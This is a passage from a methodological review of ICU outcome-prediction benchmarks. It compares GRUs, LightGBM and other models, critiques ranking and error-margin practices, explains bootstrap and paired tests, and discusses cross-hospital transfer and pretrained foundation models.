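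The choice of hospital doesn't explain much either. The GRU's lead on kidney injury is smallest in HiRID, at 2.0 points, so something about the Bern data may suit tree models, but the GRU still leads by 4.5 points on sepsis there. LightGBM also does well on organ failure outside Bern. In the harmonised data of Burger and colleagues, LightGBM with summary features was the best single-hospital or single-database model for circulatory failure within 8 hours on MIMIC-IV, and for respiratory failure within 24 hours on eICU.

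The Bern benchmark has more variables, especially drugs. These should help every model, but neither team tested whether they help tree-based models more than neural networks. Drugs probably matter because they are used to define the label, which is the biggest difference between the two benchmarks.

Yèche and colleagues define circulatory failure as lactate above 2 mmol/l together with either a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg or treatment with a drug that supports the circulation. A patient has respiratory failure when the oxygen pressure in arterial blood, divided by the fraction of oxygen in the air they breathe, is below 300 mmHg. Both definitions depend only on the patient's current state. A patient with a lactate of 1.9 mmol/l and a pressure of 67 mmHg is close to circulatory failure regardless of earlier measurements, and a decision tree can detect this by applying thresholds to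 current values. This fits the finding that summary features added nothing for circulatory failure.

YAIB's labels describe change, such as a rise in creatinine or the SOFA score, or several hours of low urine output. A GRU can learn to track these quantities, but LightGBM receives summary features that cover the whole stay so far and obscure what happened recently.

This combination of labels and inputs is the most plausible explanation, but it is untested. If it is correct, LightGBM should catch up on kidney injury once it receives the lowest creatinine of the past week and the average urine output of the past six hours. There is some support for this from sepsis, where LightGBM beat an LSTM in experiments by Cohen and colleagues after receiving features that capture the shape of a series. If LightGBM does catch up, the GRU's advantage in YAIB would come from saving researchers the work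 of designing features, which is useful, rather than from finding patterns that trees can't use.

### A missing row in YAIB's comparison

Van de Water and colleagues print YAIB's HiRID mortality scores beside those of the Bern benchmark. For LightGBM, they cite the Bern AUPRC of 54.6, from a version that used only current values. YAIB's LightGBM uses summary features, so the two scores in the comparison are from different models. Yèche and colleagues also reported 62.6 for a version with summary features in the Bern benchmark.

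Because of the omission, the printed table shows LightGBM trailing the transformer by 6.4 points in the Bern benchmark, when the better version of LightGBM led by 1.6. The printed row also makes LightGBM look unusually robust to the change of benchmark. With the same 24-hour cohort rule, it appears to lose 6.9 points of AUPRC on moving from the Bern pipeline to YAIB's, while the other four models lose 14 to 15. With the correct row, LightGBM loses 14.9 points. The change of pipeline lowered all the models' scores by about the same amount and left their order nearly unchanged.

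### Turning twelve results into one ranking

Papers often summarise a results table in one sentence, such as "our model wins on 7 of 12 benchmarks". In YAIB, which has 12 results from three tasks in four databases, the GRU has the highest AUROC in seven. Four of those seven wins are for predicting kidney injury, and without that task the GRU wins three of eight.

The next table summarises the same AUROCs in three common ways, with and without kidney injury. A model's mean rank is its average position among the six, where 1 is best. A shared first place counts as half a first place.

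| Model | Mean AUROC (12 results) | Mean rank (12) | First places (12) | Mean AUROC (8 results) | Mean rank (8) | First places (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 84.8 | 1.7 | 7 | 83.0 | 2.0 | 3 |
| TCN | 84.3 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 82.5 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Transformer | 84.1 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 82.4 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| LSTM | 83.3 | 4.1 | 0 | 81.5 | 4.4 | 0 |
| LightGBM | 81.1 | 4.3 | 2 | 79.9 | 4.0 | 2 |
| Logistic regression | 79.5 | 5.7 | 0 | 79.8 | 5.5 | 0 |

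The GRU ranks first in every column, which is reasonable evidence that it is a good default among these six models for this mix of tasks. The order of the other five depends on the method.

A mean score across tasks doesn't show which tasks produce the difference between two models. The GRU's average lead over LightGBM is 3.7 points, but both average 85.6 on mortality, so the overall mean doesn't help someone choose between them for predicting death. The mean also counts a point of AUROC equally in every task, so a few tasks with large gaps can decide the result. On the eight results without kidney injury, LightGBM is level with logistic regression by mean score because its losses on sepsis cancel its gains on mortality.

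A mean rank does not show how large the gaps between models are. LightGBM beats the GRU by 0.1 points on mortality in MIMIC-IV and logistic regression by 11.8 points on kidney injury in eICU, but each gap counts as one place. This is why LightGBM has a better mean rank than the LSTM when kidney injury is excluded (4.0 against 4.4), even though it scores 1.6 points lower on average.

Counting first places ignores lower places, so the result depends heavily on which models are compared. The TCN has half a win in the table, fewer than LightGBM, although it usually comes second or third. If van de Water and colleagues had left out the GRU, the TCN would have gained five of the GRU's seven wins and led the count with 5.5. Researchers can therefore change how many wins a new model gets by choosing which models to compare it with.

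The ranking also depends on the metric and on which tasks are counted. By AUPRC, the GRU ranks first in six of the 12 results and LightGBM in three. Without the kidney injury task, LightGBM ranks first in three of the remaining eight and the GRU in two. Adding the length-of-stay and creatinine tasks to the original 12 gives 20 results, in which the GRU has seven first places and the transformer 6.5.

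The 12 results are also not independent. All four kidney injury results use the same label rule and the same summary features, so if those features leave out something LightGBM needs, it loses all four for the same reason. A fairer summary gives one line per task, with the size of the gap in each database, and then shows whether the overall order stays the same when any single task is removed. A hospital or researcher interested in one task can read just the line for that task.

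### What the margin after a score means

YAIB reports AUROCs of 87.7 ± 0.2 for LightGBM and 87.6 ± 0.1 for the GRU for predicting mortality in MIMIC-IV. The number after ± is the standard deviation over repeated cross-validation, the typical distance of one result from the average.

YAIB's printed margins come from repeats on the same patients, so they largely miss the uncertainty that arises because the hospitals could have admitted different people. For mortality in HiRID, with 1,097 deaths among 12,859 stays, a standard approximation puts this uncertainty at about 0.7 points for an AUROC of 85, while the printed margin for the GRU is 0.2. In eICU, with about 6,200 deaths, the approximation gives 0.3 and the printed margin is 0.1.

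The Bern benchmark's error margins capture even less of the uncertainty, because they come from ten training runs on a single split. Its test set contains about 185 deaths, so an AUROC of 90.5 has an uncertainty of roughly 1.5 points. The transformer leads LightGBM by 0.3 points, a fifth of that uncertainty.

Both teams put the best score in bold, along with every score within one standard deviation of it. This makes a table easier to read, but it is not a statistical test. Two models can both appear in bold when one is reliably better, and one can appear in bold without the other even though their order would reverse with other patients.

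The ± margins don't cover changes in the set-up. Van de Water and colleagues report two sets of sepsis scores on MIMIC-IV, both under their own definition of sepsis. The GRU scores 83.6 ± 0.3 and LightGBM 77.5 ± 0.3 in the main results, but they score 79.2 ± 0.1 and 75.9 ± 0.2 in the experiment on sepsis definitions. The set-up presumably changed between the two. The GRU's score fell by 4.4 points, about 15 times the larger of its two margins, and its lead over LightGBM shrank from 6.1 to 3.3 points.

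### Why 25 runs are not 25 experiments

An ordinary t-test on the 25 differences between two models, one from each fold of each repeat, can make a lead look more certain than it is. The test compares the average difference with its standard error. Suppose the GRU leads by 0.4 points on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5. Dividing 0.5 by the square root of 25 gives a standard error of 0.1, so the lead is four times its standard error and looks conclusive.

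The calculation assumes that the 25 runs are independent, but they share most of their patients. If the database happens to include an unusual group of patients on whom the GRU performs well, that group improves its results in all five repeats. With 100 repeats, the naive standard error would shrink to 0.02 even though the data would include no new patients.

A widely used correction adds the ratio of test to training patients under the square root. The standard error becomes 0.5 × √(1/25 + 1/4), or 0.27, and the lead is only 1.5 times as large. The correction is approximate, but it keeps the standard error from shrinking towards zero as more runs are added.

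### Comparing two models on the same patients

A better approach accounts for both models being tested on the same patients. Some patients are hard for any model, such as someone who seems to be recovering and then has a sudden bleed. A test set with many such patients lowers both scores, so the difference between them varies less than either score does. If each AUROC has a standard error of 0.7 and the two errors have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference is 0.7 × √(2 × (1 − 0.9)), or about 0.3. Treating the errors as independent would give about 1.0.

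The bootstrap estimates this uncertainty without any formula:

1. Save both models' predictions for every test patient.
2. Draw patients at random, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the test set. Some patients will appear twice and others not at all.
3. Compute both scores on this sample and note the difference.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is a confidence interval for the gap.

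If the interval for the difference between two models excludes zero, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance in which patients were in the test set. For hourly tasks, resampling has to draw whole patients with all of their hours, because drawing single hours would treat a ten-day stay as 240 separate patients and make the interval far too narrow.

A paired randomisation test assumes that two models are equally good, so it shouldn't matter which of them made which prediction. The test swaps the models' predictions for about half of the patients, chosen at random, recomputes the difference in score, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of these shuffled differences that are at least as large as the real one. Fracarolli and Riezler (2026) use both this test and the bootstrap in *Which Model, For Which Variable?*, with 10,000 shuffles and 2,000 bootstrap samples. They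 recompute the complete score each time because their metric is an average of ratios and can't be split into one number per patient.

Their study, which compares models that forecast ICU measurements, also shows how much chance can affect results from a small database. They measured how much a combination of models improved on the best single model, using half of the validation patients to fit the combination and the other half to score it. Across five different splits, the gain changed very little in the three large databases. In the smallest database, with 4,490 stays from Mannheim in Germany, it ranged from 1% to 11%, so a team that ran only one split could have published either figure.

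These tests treat the trained models as fixed. Retraining the same network gives slightly different predictions, so several training runs are still necessary, along with the bootstrap over patients. Making many comparisons also produces false positives. Six models form 15 pairs, which makes 300 comparisons across 20 prediction problems. If all the models were equally good, about 15 of these would still pass the usual 5% threshold. Choosing the main comparison before testing avoids most of these false positives.

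With enough patients, almost any gap becomes statistically clear, however small. The GRU's lead of 0.3 points on mortality in eICU may well be real, given more than 113,000 stays, and amounts to ordering three more pairs of patients correctly per thousand. Its lead of 6.3 points on kidney injury amounts to 63 more pairs per thousand, which is too large a difference to be plausibly due to chance. Tests that compare models on the same patients are most useful for gaps between about half a point and two points, a range that includes much of the published progress.

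### Summary statistics against specialised networks

Research from 2024 onwards has mostly found that boosted trees remain hard to beat when they get decent features. *Benchmarking with MIMIC-IV, an irregular, spare clinical time series dataset* (2024) reports that XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, performed best at predicting both death and length of stay, ahead of an LSTM and a TCN. Pretraining on large collections of records has not clearly changed this for predicting death in hospital. *PULSE-ICU* (2025) reports AUROCs of 0.880 for its pretrained network and 0.886 for XGBoost.

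Nie, Wu and Kuo (2026), in *A Statistical Approach for Modeling Irregular Multivariate Time Series with Missing Observations*, went further and removed the time dimension. They describe each variable by four numbers: the mean and standard deviation of its values, and of the changes between consecutive measurements. XGBoost then makes predictions from these numbers, with the same settings on every dataset. On the mortality task of the MIMIC-III benchmark, it reached an AUROC of 85.9 ± 0.8, compared with 85.7 ± 0.2 for the best network, a GRU variant designed for missing data. On the 2012 PhysioNet competition data, XGBoost reached 85.7 ± 0.9, compared with 85.1 ± 0.8 for a vision transformer that reads the series as line graphs.

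These results better support the claim that XGBoost matches the networks than the claim that it beats them. Nie and colleagues copied the networks' scores from earlier papers. The margins on those scores come from repeated training runs, while XGBoost's come from five folds, so they measure different things. The test patients also differ, and a paired test is impossible without the networks' predictions for each patient. Under these conditions, a gap of 0.2 points is no evidence of an advantage. The practical case for XGBoost is stronger, because it needs a tiny fraction of the computation.

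Nie and colleagues also argue that the gains come more from the features than from the choice of classifier. Their results only partly support this. On MIMIC-III, replacing a forward-filled table with the features raised logistic regression from 76.1 to 83.4, but XGBoost only from 85.7 to 85.9. With the same features, a support vector machine scored 78.3.

One study of the 2019 PhysioNet sepsis data used a single label per record for whether sepsis ever occurred, instead of predicting sepsis hour by hour.

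| Model on the 2019 sepsis data | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Best published network | 89.2 | 53.1 |
| XGBoost with the four summary features | 90.0 | 54.8 |
| XGBoost on the raw hourly table | 95.6 | 80.1 |
| XGBoost on markers of which cells have a value | 94.2 | not reported |

The new method beats the published networks but loses by a wide margin to plain XGBoost on raw data. Even a model given only indicators of which measurements exist, without their values, beats the networks by 5 points. Nie and colleagues conclude that the pattern of missing values is strongly linked to the sepsis label. Record length could be part of the explanation. They padded shorter records with zeros, so the indicators also show how long each patient was observed. Whatever the reason, successive networks differed by fractions of a point on this dataset while a simple baseline was several points ahead.

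Rankings built from separate studies can also mislead when some methods have few results. *Machine learning for predicting mortality in patients with sepsis*, a meta-analysis, pools AUROCs by type of model. On validation data, logistic regression has a pooled AUROC of 0.81 from 46 results, and random forests and XGBoost lie between 0.81 and 0.83. The highest validation AUROC, 0.94, comes from a deep learning method that appears in only one study. A method with a single result can easily top such a ranking by luck or because its patients' outcomes were easy to predict, and the meta-analysis rightly recommends external confirmation.

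### Different winners for different variables

Fracarolli and Riezler avoid several of these problems by training all their models on the same patients. Each model uses 24 hours of data to forecast the next 24 hours of 94 variables, including laboratory values, vital signs and drug doses. The data come from MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV, eICU, HiRID and the Mannheim dataset.

The original pool had 14 members, including recurrent networks, transformers, two general forecasting models used without further training, and a rule that repeats the last value. DenseAR, a network that predicts hour by hour and feeds its own predictions back in, was the best single model on all five databases. The team then added LightGBM, with one model per variable and seven simple summaries as inputs, including the hours since the last measurement. LightGBM had the lowest validation error on all five databases, beating DenseAR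 by 1.7% to 11.1%. It also had the lowest error in 57% to 76% of the combinations of variable and forecast hour with enough test data.

The difference in tuning makes this result more convincing, because LightGBM ran with one fixed configuration everywhere, while the team had stored 290 configurations of DenseAR for the Mannheim data alone. But the result is less convincing because the team added LightGBM after it had already used the test set once, as it openly states, and because the networks did not receive the hours since the last measurement as an explicit number.

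LightGBM did best on laboratory values and rarely recorded variables. For drugs, the best network beat it by 2.4% to 9.6%. This difference makes sense because staff decide the doses. The best network also varied by database. Before LightGBM was added to the comparison, STraTS, a transformer designed for irregular data, won 12% of the combinations in Mannheim and 40% in MIMIC-IV.

A weighted average of all the models, with separate weights for each variable, beat LightGBM by 2.9% to 5.9%. The gain was statistically significant on four databases. The 2.9% gain in Mannheim was significant at the 5% level, but the 5.3% gain on HiRID, the second largest, was not (p = 0.11). The size of a gain alone therefore doesn't show whether it is reliable, even within one study.

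The metric in this study averages the error over variables with equal weight, so a rare but important test counts as much as heart rate. However, this also meant that in HiRID, one drug with only 12 recorded values accounted for 41% of its group's error. Fracarolli and Riezler therefore leave variables with fewer than 100 observations out of their group results. Any benchmark that averages over many tasks could set a similar minimum.

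They conclude that a ranking of architectures transfers less well than the practice of combining models. The evidence supports this for forecasting, but their study does not show whether it also holds for predicting outcomes such as death or sepsis.

### Language models against trained baselines

Large language models can make predictions from a written description of a patient without any training on the task. *ICU Time-Series Prediction Benchmark* is a public leaderboard that puts them beside trained models such as XGBoost and LSTMs. It covers kidney injury, death and sepsis in HiRID, eICU and MIMIC-IV, and visitors can sort by AUROC, AUPRC or a combined number called the PULSE score. (It is unrelated to the PULSE-ICU network.)

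For each language model, visitors can display every prompting approach or only the best one. If the best approach is chosen by test score, displaying only that one gives the language model an unfair advantage over a baseline tuned on validation data. For example, if five prompts are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of the five will score about 1.2 points above their average. Displaying every approach shows how large the spread is.

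CAREBench, from *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events*, also compares Qwen3-32B, a language model that gets no training on the task, with boosted trees, random forests, transformers and Mamba (a newer kind of sequence network).

Other studies use clinical notes instead of measurements. In *Benchmarking LLMs for Predictive Applications in the Intensive Care Units*, Malhotra, Devadiga and colleagues (2025) used doctors' notes to predict whether a patient's shock index (heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure) would become abnormal. They turned the notes into numbers with three language models and with older, much smaller methods, then trained simple classifiers on those numbers. The highest AUROC, 0.75, came from logistic regression using two of the older methods, Word2Vec and Doc2Vec, together. The best large language model, GatorTron, which was trained on clinical text, reached 0.68.

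Malhotra and colleagues reasonably conclude that the large models were no better than the small ones, but the study could hardly have detected a difference. Only 87 of its 442 patients developed an abnormal index. A test set of a fifth of the patients contains about 17 cases, which gives an AUROC of 0.70 a standard error of nearly 8 points. The headline figure is GatorTron's weighted recall of 80.5%, the highest among the language models, but a model that always predicts "normal" would do about as well because 80.3% of the patients had a normal index. The study also lacks a baseline trained on heart rate and blood pressure, the two measurements that define the outcome.

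*ClinicRealm* (2024, since extended with newer models) is broader, comparing 15 GPT-style language models with 5 older BERT-style ones and 11 conventional methods. On clinical notes, the leading language models, such as GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, clearly beat BERT models trained on the task. On structured records, the kind of data in YAIB, specialised models still do better when there is plenty of training data. Language models are therefore most promising for ICU prediction where a hospital has few labelled patients, or where the notes contain information that the measurements lack.

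GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 date from 2025, so the results may understate what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. Repeating the comparison with newer models would take little work because the trained baselines and cohorts already exist. A fair comparison would choose the prompt using validation patients, include LightGBM with summary features, and compare predictions patient by patient.

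## Testing a model on another hospital's patients

Almost every ranking so far comes from testing models on patients from the same database as the training patients. This measures how well a model works for new patients at a hospital whose practices it has already learned. In external validation, researchers test the model on patients from a hospital or database that supplied no training data, which is closer to the situation of a hospital adopting a model built elsewhere. Scores usually fall, by amounts that vary widely depending on the training and test hospitals.

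### What changes from one hospital to the next

A mortality model estimates P(*Y* = 1 | *x*), the probability that a patient with measurements *x* will die. A new hospital can differ in which values of *x* are common, in how *x* relates to mortality, or both.

The mix of patients mainly affects which values are common, and it can lower the AUROC even of a model that gives every patient exactly the right risk. If half the patients in one hospital have a 1% risk of death and half have a 40% risk, such a model has an AUROC of 0.80. In a hospital where the two risks are 10% and 20%, its AUROC is 0.60 because the patients are harder to tell apart.

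Treatment policy changes how measurements relate to outcomes. If one hospital starts vasopressors early and another waits, the same blood pressure can belong to a much sicker patient at the first hospital. Models without drug inputs, such as YAIB's, can't tell the two patients apart.

Hospitals also differ in what they measure and how often. The fact that lactate was measured is a warning sign in a hospital where doctors order the test only when they are worried, but not in one where every patient gets it each morning.

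Finally, hospitals record outcomes differently. In YAIB, the sepsis label requires a culture for Boston patients but not for Bern patients, so a model trained in Boston is tested on a different label in Bern. A unit that transfers dying patients to an ordinary ward will record fewer ICU deaths than one that keeps them.

These differences usually occur together, so it is hard to tell from a lower score at a new hospital what caused it. Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, reviewed published tests of this kind and found them hard to interpret. The studies relied on the same few datasets, did not explicitly state differences in patient mix and reported only AUROC. One remedy is to train a local model as well and compare both models on the same test patients. The local model's score gives an idea of what is achievable at the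 new hospital, which the imported model's score at its original hospital does not.

### YAIB's transfer matrix

Van de Water and colleagues ran this comparison for ICU mortality. They trained a GRU on each of four databases and tested it on all four. They also trained a GRU on three databases together and tested it on the fourth. The table gives the AUROCs on a scale of 100, as in the rest of this section.

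| Trained on | Tested on Amsterdam | Tested on HiRID | Tested on eICU | Tested on MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmsterdamUMCdb | 83.9 | 79.6 | 77.8 | 80.4 |
| HiRID | 80.5 | 84.8 | 77.3 | 80.5 |
| eICU | 82.1 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 86.0 |
| MIMIC-IV | 81.6 | 78.5 | 81.7 | 87.6 |
| The other three, pooled | 82.5 | 79.6 | 82.4 | 83.9 |

The Amsterdam model scores 83.9 on Amsterdam patients and 77.8 on eICU, a drop of 6.1 points. But a model trained on eICU scores 86.0 there, so a hospital group that used the Amsterdam model instead of a local one would lose 8.2 points. The eICU model scores 86.0 on both eICU and MIMIC-IV, but on MIMIC-IV it is 1.6 points below the local model, which scores 87.6.

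In all twelve transfers between databases, the model trained elsewhere scores 1.6 to 8.7 points lower than the one trained locally. On this task, LightGBM and the four networks score within about one point of each other in each database, so the source of the training data matters more than the choice among those models.

The loss is 1.6 points when moving from eICU to MIMIC-IV and 4.3 points in the other direction. A plausible reason is that eICU covers 208 hospitals and MIMIC-IV only one, so training data from eICU reflect many more ways of running a unit. HiRID is the only one of the four databases on which every model trained elsewhere does worse than the local model by more than 5 points.

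Pooling three databases gives little or no improvement over training on the best single one. The pooled model scores 82.4 on eICU, against 81.7 for the best single-source model. It is very slightly ahead in Amsterdam and ties on HiRID. On MIMIC-IV it scores 2.1 points below the model trained on eICU alone, so adding Dutch and Swiss patients to the American ones seems to have made the model worse for MIMIC-IV's Boston patients.

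Van de Water and colleagues describe training on equal-sized samples from each database, but the local scores are identical to those in their main results, which used the full cohorts. If the transferred models were trained on fewer patients than the local ones, part of the performance loss on the two large American databases is due to sample size rather than the change of hospital.

AUPRC rises with prevalence, so a model can score higher on another hospital's patients if more of them die. The eICU model has an AUPRC of 35.6 on eICU, where the death rate is 5.5%, and 49.2 in Amsterdam, where it is 15.8%. The local Amsterdam model scores 53.8, so a paper that reported only the eICU model's two scores would make the transfer look more successful than it was. The MIMIC-IV and HiRID models also have higher AUPRCs in Amsterdam (up from 42.8 to 50.9 and from 39.4 to 46.1), and both score below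 the local model.

Calibration can suffer too. A model trained on patients with a 5.5% death rate may well underestimate the risk in a unit where the death rate is almost three times as high. A hospital can often correct this by shifting and rescaling the predictions using data from a modest number of local patients, but it has to check the calibration first.

### Trees and networks on seven databases

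The YAIB matrix covers one network and one task. In 2024, Burger and colleagues tested more models and tasks, using their harmonised data with treatment variables. They compared logistic regression, LightGBM and four kinds of network at predicting death within 24 hours, circulatory failure within 8 hours, respiratory failure within 24 hours and kidney failure within 48 hours, with predictions made hourly or every five minutes. They held out each of seven databases in turn for testing and trained the models on the rest.

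The comparison between models is reasonably fair. The team chose every model's main settings by grid search, using validation patients from the training databases only, so the target had no influence on the choice. LightGBM received hand-built features from each patient's history. The table shows LightGBM's AUROC when trained locally, then when the target hospital was held out, for the five databases of mostly adult patients from Europe and the United States.

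| Target | Death | Circulatory failure | Respiratory failure | Kidney failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 97.3, 95.6 | 95.6, 94.5 | 81.1, 78.0 | 89.8, 88.0 |
| eICU | 95.8, 92.2 | 96.0, 95.2 | 83.6, 80.4 | 85.6, 82.2 |
| HiRID | 94.5, 92.8 | 92.6, 91.5 | 78.1, 75.7 | 93.7, 93.2 |
| AmsterdamUMCdb | 95.9, 91.3 | 97.5, 95.9 | 82.0, 78.1 | 95.6, 96.2 |
| Salzburg | 88.8, 84.4 | 91.6, 88.8 | 81.4, 79.0 | 90.8, 90.0 |

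The local model scores better in 19 of the 20 cases. The average loss is 2.2 points, smaller than most losses in YAIB's matrix. The tasks, inputs and training pools all differ from YAIB's, so the reason for the smaller loss is unclear. Among the held-out models, LightGBM has the best score in 16 of the 20 cases and a neural network has the best score in the other four.

Simpler models may transfer better between hospitals because they have less room to learn one hospital's quirks, but the evidence is mixed. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, a study of death, length of stay and readmission in European and American data, found that simpler, interpretable models often transferred more robustly than black-box ones and needed less local data (TU Dresden, 2026). Burger and colleagues' results don't show the same advantage. Over the same 20 cases, logistic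 regression also lost 2.2 points on average, compared with 2.4 for the GRU, and it scored lower than the GRU both before and after transfer.

The team also trained models on one database at a time and reported the best source for each target. For the two American targets, the best single source beat the pool in six of eight cases and tied in one, which matches YAIB's finding that eICU alone was the better source for MIMIC-IV. For the three European targets, the pool usually did better. But Burger and colleagues point out that a hospital couldn't choose the best source in advance, because that requires testing on labelled local patients. The pooled scores are therefore the realistic estimate of performance at a new hospital.

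Models for predicting kidney failure transferred especially well between HiRID, Amsterdam and Salzburg. Burger and colleagues note that these three record data about every five minutes, and suggest that recording resolution matters for this task. That may be right, but all three are also European, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Models transferred poorly to a Chinese children's ICU where the average age is under one year. LightGBM's AUROC for death fell from 90.3 with local training to 79.6 with training elsewhere, and for kidney failure from 78.9 to 68.5. Normal heart rates and creatinine levels in infants are very different from those in adults, so a model trained mostly on adults would be expected to perform worse.

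### When measurement habits change

In *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, published in October 2026, Benjamin Pike tested whether the information in one hospital's measurement habits is still useful elsewhere. The task was to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data. Pike trained on 7,762 patients from the newer of MIMIC-III's two record systems, then tested on 21,682 later patients from the same hospital in MIMIC-IV and 43,878 patients from 204 eICU hospitals.

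The models differed only in their inputs. The simplest used mainly the latest value of each variable. The second added summaries of how each variable changed over time, such as trends and variability. The third also included when and how often staff had taken readings.

| Inputs | AUROC on MIMIC-IV | AUROC on eICU |
|---|---|---|
| Latest values | 84.9 | 79.0 |
| With the course of each variable | 87.0 | 81.9 |
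| With measurement patterns as well | 87.6 | 81.8 |

The course of each variable improved results by two to three points, both at the same hospital a few years later and at the other hospitals. Measurement patterns helped at the same hospital but made no difference on average at the others. Pike's main metric was log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions heavily. When every eICU hospital counted equally, the patterns made log loss slightly but reliably worse, and improved it in only 48% of the hospitals.

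Pike then reversed the direction and trained models on eICU. These models did benefit from measurement patterns, both in eICU hospitals left out of training and in the two Boston cohorts. The benefit remained when Pike cut the eICU training set to 7,762 patients, the size of the original training set. With a larger Boston training set, the patterns gave no clear benefit on eICU. Pike suggests that a model needs to see many hospitals' measurement habits to learn which patterns mean something everywhere. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the eICU and Boston data also differ in other ways.

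Pike also deleted measurements at random to imitate a hospital that measures less, then tested eICU models trained on complete records. With half of the measurements gone, the patterns no longer gave a clear benefit, and with three quarters gone they did harm. Retraining on equally thinned records restored the benefit but worsened predictions on complete ones. Hospital staff don't skip measurements at random, so the size of these effects may differ in real hospitals. The experiment takes little extra work, though, and any team with an external test could add it.

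All of Pike's main comparisons use the same learning method with different inputs, so unequal tuning is not much of a concern. Three other tree-based methods gave the same result, that the course of each variable transfers. Penalised logistic regression got worse as the inputs grew richer, another sign that simple models aren't necessarily robust.

Devadiga, Singh and colleagues, in *Generalizing intensive care AI across time scales in resource-limited settings*, looked at recording frequency alone. They pretrained a transformer on vital signs from 984 stays in an eight-bed children's ICU in New Delhi, using five-minute steps. They then applied it unchanged to data in steps of 10 to 60 minutes, and a classifier built on its output predicted shock eight hours ahead with AUROCs of 78 to 88. The result is encouraging for hospitals where nurses chart vital signs by hand, but the test was easy.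 The team made the coarser data by taking medians of the five-minute data from the same monitors, and the label is a ratio of heart rate to blood pressure, both of which are model inputs.

### How much local data a pretrained model saves

A hospital with some labelled data from its own patients can fine-tune an imported model instead of using it unchanged or training a local one from scratch. Fine-tuning starts from the imported model's weights and continues the training on local patients.

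Van de Water and colleagues fine-tuned the eICU model on HiRID, where it had scored 79.4 unadapted against 84.8 for a local model. They used growing samples of up to about 10,000 Bern stays and compared the fine-tuned model with a GRU trained from scratch on the same stays. Fine-tuning helped at every sample size, most clearly below about 4,000 stays. At Bern's rate of about 1,500 eligible stays a year, collecting 4,000 would take between two and three years, and they would include roughly 340 deaths. Many smaller units would need far longer. The experiment covers one network, one pair of databases and one task, and has no tree baseline.

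Burger and colleagues included LightGBM in a similar test on HiRID, predicting circulatory failure and death. They pretrained a GRU on labelled data from all the other databases, then fine-tuned it on HiRID. With up to about 10,000 HiRID admissions for training, the GRU beat a LightGBM trained only on HiRID. With more admissions, the two performed roughly the same. Burger and colleagues conclude that deep networks may be preferable when a large pool of outside data is available.

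However, only the GRU gets outside data in this test, although LightGBM can use it too. Elsewhere in the same paper, LightGBM trained on all the databases together, including the target's own training patients, beat the purely local LightGBM on all four tasks in both HiRID and Salzburg. On MIMIC-IV and eICU, which are much larger, the extra data lowered its scores by 0.4 to 1.9 points. The test still lacks a LightGBM baseline trained on the pooled data plus a small local sample.

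### Pretraining without labels

Developers pretrain the newest models on a task that needs no labels, such as forecasting the next measurements, so they can use every stay in every database. They call the result a foundation model if it can then be used for many tasks.

Jagd, DeVries and Winther (2025), in *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series*, did this inside YAIB, using its cohorts and variables. Their network, the Bi-Axial Transformer, applies attention along time and across variables. During pretraining, it forecast the next two hours of a stay from at least 12 hours of data. They pretrained it on two of MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV and eICU, then fine-tuned it on samples of the third to predict death. The table shows the results with eICU held out.

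| eICU stays used for training | Pretrained, all weights fine-tuned | Pretrained, only the final layer fine-tuned | Same network from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47.9 | 64.1 | 65.5 |
| 500 | 77.8 | 71.7 | 72.8 |
| 1,000 | 81.4 | 74.2 | 75.7 |
| 5,000 | 84.3 | 77.9 | 82.3 |
| 9,506 | 85.1 | 78.3 | 83.5 |

Pretraining adds nearly six points at 1,000 stays and under two at 9,506, a pattern similar to that in YAIB's own experiment. With 100 stays, which contain about six deaths, a fully fine-tuned model does no better than guessing. On MIMIC-III, full fine-tuning still failed at 500 stays, with an AUROC of 35. A pretrained model may therefore not help a very small unit.

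The eICU run is the only one of the three that tests transfer to new hospitals. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV come from the same Boston hospital, so when either is the target, the other is in the pretraining data. Jagd and colleagues found that fine-tuning only the final layer worked best on MIMIC-III. They credit the larger pretraining set of over 270,000 stays, but pretraining on data from the same hospital could explain the result just as well.

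They tuned all models by the same two-step search, but their only two baselines were transformers trained from scratch, with no LightGBM or GRU. The plain transformer reached only 71.1 on eICU with 9,506 stays, while YAIB's transformer reached 84.1 in Amsterdam with at most about 8,400 training stays. Scores from different databases aren't directly comparable, but the 13-point difference suggests that the baseline was weak. YAIB's LightGBM scored 84.5 in Amsterdam under the same conditions, so LightGBM could well have competed with the pretrained model on eICU.

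*PULSE-ICU* pretrains a larger network on raw MIMIC-IV events, keeping more than 900 event types, and tests it on eICU, HiRID and the 2012 PhysioNet competition data. Without adaptation, the network averaged an AUROC of about 65 across tasks. With 1% of HiRID's labelled data, its AUROC rose to between 81 and 86. After fine-tuning on 30% of the target dataset, it beat the same network trained from scratch on the full dataset, except on eICU, where local data are plentiful.

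Their most striking result is an AUROC of 92.7 for ICU death on HiRID, against 84.9 for the best YAIB model. They copied the YAIB scores without rerunning the models, and the cohorts differ. Their HiRID cohort has 31,517 stays, while YAIB's mortality cohort has 12,859, and only about 15,000 HiRID stays last longer than a day. If the score covers their whole cohort, more than half of the patients had left or died before the 24-hour input window ended, which makes the task far easier. On eICU, where the two cohorts are closer in size, their lead is only 0.4 points of AUROC, and LightGBM has a slightly higher AUPRC.

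The 2012 competition data are also a weaker external test than they seem, because they come from an earlier release of MIMIC, so their patients are from the same hospital as the pretraining data.

ICareFM is the largest of these models. Burger and colleagues pretrained it on 650,000 stays from the United States, Europe and China to predict when events will happen. They report that it consistently outperforms conventional models and other foundation models, including at hospitals and on tasks not included in its training.

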